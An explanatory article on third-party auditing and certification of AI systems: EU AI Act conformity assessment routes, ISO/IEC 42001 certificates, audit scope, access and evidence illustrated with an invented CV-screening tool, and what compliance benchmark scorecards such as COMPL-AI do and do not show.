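# Third-party auditing of AI systems for regulatory certification: what a compliance scorecard can and cannot prove

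## Audits, certificates and the laws that call for them

In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor uses an AI system assesses it against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. Auditors often report the outcome as a scorecard, which gives a score or a pass or fail for each requirement. Under some laws, a good outcome leads to a certificate or to permission to sell. Lifts, toys and medical devices have gone through similar procedures for decades, but applying them to AI is recent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, an official overview of the EU's main AI law, gives one reason for doing so: people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone turned down for a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether they were treated unfairly.

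The AI Act is the most elaborate of the laws that rely on such assessments, and it takes much of its vocabulary from European product-safety law. Other schemes are narrower. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026.

### Who assesses, and what the assessment is called

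European law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Suppose a software company sells a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs, and a bank wants to buy it. If the company checks the tool against a list of requirements, that is a self-assessment. If the bank sends its own specialists to examine the tool before signing, that is a second-party audit. The bank has good reason to look for faults, but it looks for those that would hurt the bank, and the findings usually stay between the two companies. A third-party audit is done by someone with no stake in the tool, who may still have a stake in the company under audit because that company commonly chooses and pays the auditor.

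Testing means feeding inputs to a system and measuring what comes out. Auditing is broader, because an auditor gathers test results, documents, logs and interviews with staff, and judges this evidence against the criteria. Certification is the formal step after that, in which a body states in writing that the criteria are met, normally for a defined scope and a limited time. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. In the EU, each member state has a single national body that grants it. Accreditation gives no information about any particular AI system that the auditor or laboratory has checked.

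These activities are often done separately. A university laboratory can test the CV tool without issuing a certificate, and a certification body can issue one after reading files and interviewing managers, without running the tool. The word "certified" on a company's website doesn't show which of these activities took place.

### Declared and demonstrated compliance

The provider of the CV tool might write, "On this audit set the gap was 3 points." The audit set is the collection of inputs on which the auditor ran the tool, here a pile of CVs. The gap is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the tool shortlisted 40 per cent of the men and 37 per cent of the women, the gap is 3 percentage points. Another auditor can check the figure by running the same version of the tool on the same CVs. If the provider wrote only, "We manage bias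 risk," no run could contradict it, because the sentence doesn't commit the provider to any particular result.

Declared compliance is a provider's statement that it complies, without evidence an outsider can check. Demonstrated compliance is backed by evidence an outsider can check or reproduce. Adding a number to a claim does not by itself demonstrate compliance. If the provider withholds both the CVs and the tool, readers have to take the 3-point figure on trust, as they would a claim with no number. Even a fully reproducible figure covers only one set of CVs, one version of the tool and one way of measuring fairness, and it does not establish whether 3 points is legally acceptable.

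*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between controls and tests. A control is a process, such as a governance structure, a documentation practice or an organisational safeguard. A test is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves under specified conditions. The paper breaks the Act's obligations into eleven requirements, lists the checks an assessor could make for each, and marks every check as a control or a test. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system at any time. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests, simulated attacks and a comparison of the model's stated confidence with its actual performance.

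The proportions depend on which methods Buscemi and colleagues picked, and they do not present their list as exhaustive. Still, the pattern affects how to read a scorecard. A pass for human oversight will often mean that the assessor found an override and a written procedure for using it. None of the seven checks would settle the empirical question of whether a hurried recruiter would ever use the override.

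Controls are more than declarations, because an auditor can open the system's logs, find the entries that the procedure requires, and so confirm a fact about the organisation. A test result, however, remains a declaration if the provider never shares the data behind it.

### From evidence to market access under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a handful of practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, leaves most alone, and places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on credit and identifying people by their faces. It can also be classed as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I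 already regulate, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements of a law. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the compliance-software firm OneTrust, set out the seven requirements that the assessment covers:

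- a risk management system;
- data governance, including the quality of training and test data;
- technical documentation;
- record-keeping, meaning automatic logs;
- information for deployers;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems (Article 17). Almost none of these requirements are numerical, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. The provider must test against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose and state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The provider therefore largely chooses the pass mark, until standards or regulators narrow the choice.

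Next the provider assembles the technical documentation, which describes the system's purpose and design, the data, the test procedures and the metrics, and includes test logs and signed, dated test reports. Its legal purpose is to show that the system complies and to let authorities and notified bodies judge whether it does. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. The public cannot see the documentation.

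The assessment then takes one of two routes. Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider carries out the assessment without any outside party. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans for the system match that documentation.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can access the training, validation and testing data, ask for further evidence, and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. To get access to the trained model, including its parameters, the body must first exhaust the other reasonable ways of verifying compliance and must make a reasoned request. If the assessment is favourable, the body issues a certificate, valid for at most four years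 for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, and then periodically audits the quality management system.

Under both routes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It then affixes the CE marking, which lets a product circulate throughout the EU market, and for most Annex III uses it registers the system in an EU database. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. A CE marking on a hiring tool will carry no such number, and a buyer should read it as the provider's own statement, supported by documentation. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

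### Which systems need an outside body

Most of the high-risk categories in Annex III do not require outside inspection. A recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that only the biometric systems in Annex III can come before a notified body. These are remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily features) and emotion recognition. Providers of systems for hiring, education, credit, policing, migration control and the courts assess their own systems.

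| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics (hiring, exams, credit and so on) | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A (toys, lifts, medical devices and others) | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law and on the standards applied | 2 August 2028 |

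The provider also makes the initial judgement of whether its system is high-risk. Even if the system falls under an Annex III heading, the provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm and so is not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning, register the system and give the authorities the assessment on request, but no outside body reviews the conclusion beforehand.

Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added to it. If a notified body is involved, it also gets the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards, the European standards written at the Commission's request. The amended Act keeps that option, provided the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications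 (technical rules the Commission can adopt itself when standards fall short) covering all of the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council spelled out that putting AI into a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to go to a third party. Machinery has left this scheme, and its AI requirements will come through the separate Machinery Regulation.

When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission's AI Office is responsible, with some exceptions, for any third-party assessment the Act requires. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and can lose the delegation at once if they do the work badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

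It is also uncertain whether enough competent bodies will exist. Annex XIV, which the amendment added, lists the codes under which a body must apply for designation. The codes are divided by product law, type of biometric system and underlying technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. A body with experience of lifts cannot declare itself competent to assess a language model. For now, bodies already designated under one of the product laws may assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin to apply.

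### Where the law stands in December 2026

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products, and older guides, including the one by Serban and colleagues, still give those dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment frameworks.

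The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A CV tool that a company first sells in November 2027 could go to new customers for years afterwards with no conformity assessment, as long as its design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

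The standards matter because of a legal rule called the presumption of conformity. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and standards are meant to turn them into specifications engineers can follow. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard, it cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement until someone shows otherwise. A standard that has been published but not cited may still be excellent engineering guidance, but following it does not create the presumption.

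EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have become a harmonised standard so far. It specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The rest are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The Commission had asked for the whole set by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

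The presumption now available is therefore a limited one. It covers Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system, and none of the seven requirements for the AI system itself. No harmonised standard yet exists that a provider could follow to gain a presumption that its system is accurate, that its training data are adequate or that human oversight of it works. (Cybersecurity has a shortcut of its own: a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too.)

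Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and manufacturers of regulated products face a similar condition. If neither is available when the rules begin to apply, these companies will need a notified body, at a time when the supply of notified bodies is uncertain. Providers of hiring or credit tools will be unaffected, since they may assess themselves with or without standards.

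A standard can settle in practice what "accurate" or "adequate" means, so people outside the standards committees have taken an interest in who writes it. The European Ombudsman, the office that investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the development of AI standards. The inquiry document includes calls to publish the committees' minutes and working papers and to make the representation of societal interests more balanced. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

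### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want something to show customers before 2027 often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system covers who is responsible for AI, how the organisation identifies risks, what records it keeps, and how it reviews and corrects its own work. A certification auditor checks whether these arrangements exist and whether staff follow them. The standard includes a list of controls, and the organisation selects the ones that apply to it and gives reasons for leaving out the rest.

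A product certificate, by contrast, covers an identified product, often a particular version, and depends on an examination of that product. The certificate that a notified body issues under Annex VII comes closer to this type because the body has assessed one system's technical documentation, although it also approves the provider's quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no error rate, no measure of the gap between groups and no verdict on any particular system. A company could hold a valid one and sell a CV tool with a 20-point gap between men and women, provided it had followed its own process for finding, recording and deciding what to do about such gaps. A good process may make that outcome less likely, but the certificate is evidence that the process exists and doesn't show how much it improves the product.

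An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the law, as the standards blogger adamleonsmith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and it did not become a harmonised standard. The British standards body BSI (2026), which also sells certification, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six requirements that Article 17 places on providers. It found no match for a regulatory compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. It found partial matches, such as optional controls, for the other three (design and testing of each AI system, data management, and monitoring after sale). ISO 9001, the general quality standard that many manufacturers hold, had only a generic match for one of the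 six.

EN 18286 fills those gaps, and BSI describes it as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. But it is also a management system standard, so a provider can follow it fully and still have to show by other means how its CV tool treats applicants. Any such certificate also covers only the departments, sites and activities that the organisation and its certifier agree to audit, which may not include the team that built the tool on offer.

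## How an independent audit of a deployed AI system is carried out

Suppose the bank has bought version 3 of the CV tool and now uses it (the figures here are invented). The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 for a particular job, and the bank shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more. Recruiters go through the shortlist on screen, highest scores first, and choose whom to interview. Last year 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied. 400 men and 370 women made the shortlist, and the recruiters interviewed 200 men and 130 women. The provider hires an audit firm because its customers want an outside opinion.

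*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an early procedure for independent audits, called the criterion audit. Its authors, who were affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, borrowed the outline from financial auditing. The auditor first learns how the system works and sets the scope. The client then submits documents, and the auditor verifies them, publishes a report and issues a certificate stating whether the system passed. Most of these steps recur in later audit designs.

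### Scope and criteria

The auditor and the provider could limit the audit to the model, the software that turns a CV into a score. They could extend it to the whole application, which adds the bank's cut-off of 70, the screen where recruiters see the names, and any other software around the model. Or they could include the entire decision process, with the recruiters as part of it.

The choice of what to audit can reverse the result. A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The women's ratio is 37/40, or 0.93, at the shortlist and 13/20, or 0.65, at the interview stage. An audit of the application alone would correctly report 0.93 but miss the 0.65.

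Either the recruiters or the screen may be responsible for that drop. If most of the women on the shortlist scored in the low 70s, their names appear on later pages, where a busy recruiter may not look. Lam and colleagues discuss a similar case. An auditor who learns about the paging from the company's risk assessment should tell the colleague who checks the statistics, because the metric may have to account for it.

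AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 Singapore pilot of application-level testing that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The organisers reasoned that the tolerable error depends on the use, and that connecting a model to a company's data and systems creates more places where something can fail. A successor programme began in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to the OECD policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

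The audit then needs criteria, which are the conditions the system must meet. Lam and colleagues say each criterion should let an auditor reach an unambiguous verdict from evidence the auditor can obtain.

One legal requirement usually turns into several criteria. For non-discrimination, Buscemi and colleagues list two tests (for gaps in the data and for differences between protected groups) and three controls (on sampling, accessibility and the involvement of affected people). New York City's hiring law explicitly requires only a statistical analysis, but Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria for it: eight on the statistics, three on who in the company is accountable for bias, and three on risk assessment. They argued that an auditor cannot tell whether the statistics are sound without knowing how the company made the choices behind them, such as which outcome counts as favourable.

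For the CV tool, the auditor and the provider agree on three criteria: shortlisting rates for men and women must differ by at most 5 percentage points on last year's applications, a named manager must review the bias results before each release, and recruiters must be able to overrule the score.

### Access

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the tool and sees the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also lists "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documentation, data and the provider's own test results.

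The term "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses it for a partial view of the model, such as the probabilities behind an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor received.

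| What the auditor can reach | Questions it opens about the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (black-box) | How large is the gap on this audit set? Does the score change if only the name changes? |
| Logs and settings | Which version and cut-off did the bank use last year? How often did recruiters overrule the score? |
| Weights and internal computations | Which parts of a CV drive the score? Does the model pick up gender from indirect clues? |
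| Training data | Whose past hiring decisions did the tool learn from? Which groups are scarce in the data? |
| Code and training procedure | What did the developers train the tool to predict: an interview, a job offer, or good work later on? |
| Staff interviews | Who chose 70 as the cut-off, and why? Who can stop a release? |

An auditor can have one of these without the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats outside-the-box access as separate from access to the model, so an auditor may have the weights but never see the training data. A company that uses someone else's model typically has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data, so an auditor working only for the bank would still need the provider's cooperation to get them.

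Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data or the procedure can spot warning signs but cannot establish how the tool on sale behaves. Black-box access lets the auditor run the finished model and gather evidence about it without requiring the provider to reveal its trade secrets.

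They also acknowledge that black-box tests miss some things, including the developers' intentions and working practices. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked for a justification earlier.

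*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own team may see everything. As of early 2026, AI laboratories had seldom given outsiders more than black-box access.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The auditor of the CV tool will receive material of very uneven value. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

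| Evidence | Example | What it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "We check every release for bias" | The provider has made this claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy document | A rule that a manager reviews bias results before release | The rule exists | Whether anyone follows it |
| Log | An entry for the manager's approval of version 3 | The approval took place, if nobody altered the log | Whether the manager read the results |
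| Test by the provider | A report of a 3-point gap | The provider reports this result for the data it chose | Which data and which runs it left out |
| Test by the auditor | The auditor's own run of version 3 on the 2,000 CVs | This version produces this gap on these CVs | Mistakes by the auditor; other CVs and versions |
| Test that others can repeat | The same run, with the CVs, the code and the tool open to other testers | The same result, with a way to catch the auditor's mistakes | Other CVs, versions and uses |

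Financial auditors rank evidence in much the same way. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, sets its rules for evidence in *AS 1105*. Under this standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking staff is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works, and collecting more poor evidence does not make up for its low quality.

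This order applies to claims about how the tool behaves. For claims about people, a log can be better evidence than a test, because running the tool could not show that the manager approved it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records from 0 to 3 by who could have altered them unnoticed. A system's own account of itself gets 0, and logs under the provider's control get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness makes later changes detectable, and 3 if protected hardware or a similar technique also prevents the provider from inventing them. An auditor with the model's weights and every file may still hold only grade 1 evidence, because the provider could have edited the files beforehand.

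A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses that excluded 82 because the pages may have been read only in part. For 74 of these, the download had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A digital seal on such a file would be valid but would cover only part of the page. The bank's log could likewise omit everyone who applied by email, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. Their scheme is a theoretical proposal, and nobody has yet measured whether audits with higher grades find more faults.

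### Testing, opinion and follow-up

The auditor can run tests or check tests the provider has run. Lam and colleagues based their procedure on checking, which saves effort when the client has its own audit team. They also thought auditors who judge their own tests may lack critical distance. They conceded that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Direct testing also yields stronger evidence by the PCAOB's ranking.

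A good compromise is reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff carried out. Here the auditor runs version 3 on last year's 2,000 CVs and compares the result with the bank's log. If the tool again shortlists 400 men and 370 women, the 3-point gap holds for this audit set. If the numbers differ, the tool or the cut-off may have changed, or the log may be incomplete.

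The auditor then submits 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, and the two scores differ in 30 pairs, or 15 per cent. This proves that a name can affect the score. But if the auditor chose those CVs because they looked likely to cause trouble, the 15 per cent can't be used as an estimate for applicants in general. The PCAOB applies the same rule to invoices that a financial auditor picks by hand.

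Auditors find it harder to establish whether recruiters overrule the tool in practice. An auditor who sits beside them for a day sees only that day, and people may behave differently when watched. The log is more useful, but three overrides in 2,000 applications could mean either that the scores are good or that recruiters don't question them. Interviews may help the auditor work out which explanation is right.

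Some auditors now use AI models for part of this work. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the model under audit, both may miss the same faults, and adding more such models helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a formula from survey statistics in which *n* reviewers whose misses have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. They cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges.

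To form an opinion, the auditor also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The measured gap is 3 points and the limit is 5, but with 1,000 people in each group, chance could plausibly shift the figure by about 4 points either way. The data therefore do not show whether the true gap exceeds 5 points, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption also changes incentives. A company that is presumed compliant gains by handing over as little data as possible, while one that must prove its compliance has a reason to hand over more.

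The report then gives a verdict on each criterion, an overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Lam and colleagues would let the client review a draft, but only for factual errors and important omissions. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a named person sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it, even if AI did much of the work. In the statement of limits for the CV tool, the auditor should write that the audit covered version 3, a cut-off of 70, one bank, one year of applications, and men and women only. The auditor should add that the shortlisting result does not apply to the interviews, where the ratio was 0.65.

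The audit is of little use to applicants if nobody acts on the 30 pairs in which the name mattered. The provider should correct the fault, and the auditor should then retest the corrected version on both old and new pairs, since the provider may have fixed only the cases it knew about.

### Two prototypes from 2026

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a kit for auditing both the organisation and the system. It contains a responsibility chart, interview questions for each role, a scoring grid and a report template. The auditor identifies people in six roles, from company leaders to members of affected communities, interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. Using the grid, which has four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading", the auditor scores the team's process separately from its results. The auditor then gives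 the system an overall rating from 1 to 4, where 1 means the auditor had too little access to judge. On a later visit, the auditor checks whether the organisation has followed the recommendations.

Two of the researchers tried the kit on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees after the firm had withdrawn the system. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and they interviewed seven people there. They also asked six practitioners for their views.

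The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the firm was active in AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. A user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but had no way to find out. The practitioners mostly found the kit clear and complete, but one called it too high-level, another found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review. Some non-technical staff struggled with the questions, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew. The researchers interviewed nobody from the affected communities.

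The largest gap is that the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the trials tested only the interview half of the kit. Under the PCAOB's rule on staff inquiries, interviews like these could not support a conclusion that a control works. The accounting firm PwC, which has an interest in a market for such services, sponsored part of the research. The researchers call the evidence exploratory.

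Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) write in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* that compliance files are often months out of date when an auditor asks for them. Their software runs compliance checks during a model's training and records the results in OSCAL, a format that the American standards agency NIST developed for cybersecurity. They added 16 fields for AI, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for it and the response to a failure.

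The main example is a credit-scoring model trained on a public set of 1,000 German loan applicants and checked against five controls. Three controls apply to the data before training. The data passed on the balance between good and bad credit risks (0.429 against a minimum of 0.20) and on the impact ratio for gender (0.818 against a minimum of 0.80), but failed on the impact ratio for age (0.286 against a minimum of 0.50). The other two apply to the trained model, which passed on accuracy (0.795 against a minimum of 0.70) and on the gender gap (0.012 against a maximum of 0.10). The developers had reweighted the data to even out gender but not age, and none of the five controls measured how the trained model treats different age groups.

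The results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes, but the accompanying text gives 0.787, which would fail. The second figure comes from "positive" rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men. Of the 1,000 applicants in this dataset, 300 are labelled "bad risk" and 700 "good risk", so those rates appear to be shares of bad risks. Calculated on good risks, the favourable outcome, the ratio would be about 0.90. The output had passed NIST's format check, which does not test whether "positive" refers to the favourable outcome for the applicant.

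An auditor can search machine-readable files, compare one release with the next and trace a failed check back to the risk it was meant to control. But the provider chooses the checks, runs them and stores the files on its own machines. Unless the auditor repeats the run, the files are only a record of the provider's own testing. The first author founded the company that develops the software, but the software is open-source, so outsiders can inspect it.

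### Broad audits and repeatable ones

Lam and colleagues favoured a precise, narrow scope because it lets others measure and compare the quality of audits. Cen and Alur add that a black-box test can stay the same when the provider redesigns the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. The test is therefore easy to repeat, and two auditors who run it on the same version should get nearly the same number. Auditors who use interviews and scoring grids may not agree as closely, and some of the practitioners who reviewed the kit from Kim and colleagues expected auditors to differ in their judgements.

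The argument for broad audits is that many failures arise outside the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. An accuracy test could not have revealed the problem with a document-tagging tool whose team, as one of its designers put it, was "building something that no one was asking for". However, methods for broad audits are less mature. Nearly two-thirds of the reviewed documents propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one.

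For the CV tool, it would make sense to repeat the shortlisting and name tests at every release, and to review the recruiters, the screen and the manager's role once a year or whenever the bank changes how it uses the scores. The scorecard should date each result separately. If the auditor interviewed the manager in March and the provider released version 4 in June, the interview does not show that anyone reviewed version 4.

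## Test corpora and scorecards: what benchmark studies measured

A test corpus is a fixed collection of inputs, with scoring rules, that testers can use to test many models. Researchers usually call it a benchmark. They wrote most benchmarks without any law in mind, so someone has to decide which benchmark stands for which legal requirement before a score can go on a compliance scorecard.

### From an article of law to a score

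In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made that choice for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They restated the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models as eighteen technical requirements and linked twelve of these to public benchmarks. The table shows how fairness, one of the twelve, becomes a score for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

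| Step | Fairness in COMPL-AI |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Annex IV: the documentation of a high-risk system must cover "potentially discriminatory impacts" |
| Technical requirement | Absence of discrimination |
| Benchmarks | Guessing people's income; recommending films |
| Metric | Gaps between men and women; overlap between lists of films |
| Threshold | None |
| Score | 0.88 for income and 0.13 for films, which average to 0.50 |

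In the income test, the model reads about ten facts about a person and decides whether that person earns more than a certain amount. The testers then calculate two gaps between the sexes. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of people classed as high earners. The equalised odds gap is the difference in hit rates or in false alarm rates, whichever is larger. The score is 1 minus the average of the two gaps, so gaps of 0.08 and 0.16 would give 0.88. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a model that put everyone in the same income class would have no gaps and score a perfect 1.00. Two of the models tested scored 1.00, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether they were fair or just put everyone in the same class.

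In the film test, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to a user with a neutral description and then to one whose description includes a characteristic such as religion or age. The score is the number of titles that appear on both lists divided by the number of different titles across the two, so lists with 10 titles in common score 10/30, or 0.33. No model scored above 0.41, so this test lowers every model's fairness score. But a different list may be better for a younger viewer, and recommending films is not much like making decisions about jobs or credit.

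Guldimann and colleagues then average the scores within each principle and across principles. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.50 for fairness and 0.86 for bias average to 0.68 for the principle of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and its average over five such principles is 0.84. They do not score a sixth principle, human oversight, because they concluded that it sets no technical requirement for the model itself.

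Six of the eighteen requirements have no benchmark. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results). The provider fills in forms for the general description of the model and for its environmental impact. The remaining two, a summary of risks and a summary of evaluations, only collect results from the other requirements.

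The team ran the suite on twelve models that were current in early 2024. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. All twelve scored 0.96 or higher on avoiding toxic content but only 0.37 to 0.63 on fairness. Resistance to attacks ranged from 0.27 for Mistral-7B to 0.80 for Claude 3 Opus, and small models tended to be less robust. Newer models have since replaced these twelve, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

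The averages are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest, because they depend on which benchmarks were run and how the scores were combined. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on robustness and Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but the testers could run only two of the five robustness benchmarks on Claude. On those two, the models' averages are almost equal, at 0.825 and 0.815. Yi-34B scores higher overall than Mixtral-8x7B (0.75 to 0.74) when the scores are averaged over principles, but lower (0.68 to 0.69) when they are averaged over technical requirements. The AI Act gives no reason to prefer either method.

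Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI "is not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance" and that they cannot turn scores into verdicts on compliance until official standards exist. They do conclude that none of the models complies, but they base this mainly on how little providers disclose about training, not on benchmark results. Two of the organisations behind the project, the company LatticeFlow and INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, were less careful when they later announced "serious compliance gaps" under the AI Act in smaller versions of DeepSeek's models. A reader could easily mistake that for a legal finding.

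Other teams have produced quite different scores from the same law. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that combines requirements from the AI Act with human rights case law and the group's own protocols. It assigns letter grades, with 65 out of 100 earning a B. MolTrust's *Frontier AI just got graded on EU law. Nobody passed* (2026) reports that the Aithos Foundation tested thirteen models as agents in ten scenarios and put legal compliance between 7 and 63 per cent. A buyer who sees an "AI Act score" needs to know whose interpretation of the Act it reflects.

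### Hidden prompts and relative grades

The AILuminate benchmark supplies pass marks, which COMPL-AI lacks. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, built it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It tests whether a general-purpose chatbot resists requests for harmful content in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and specialised advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

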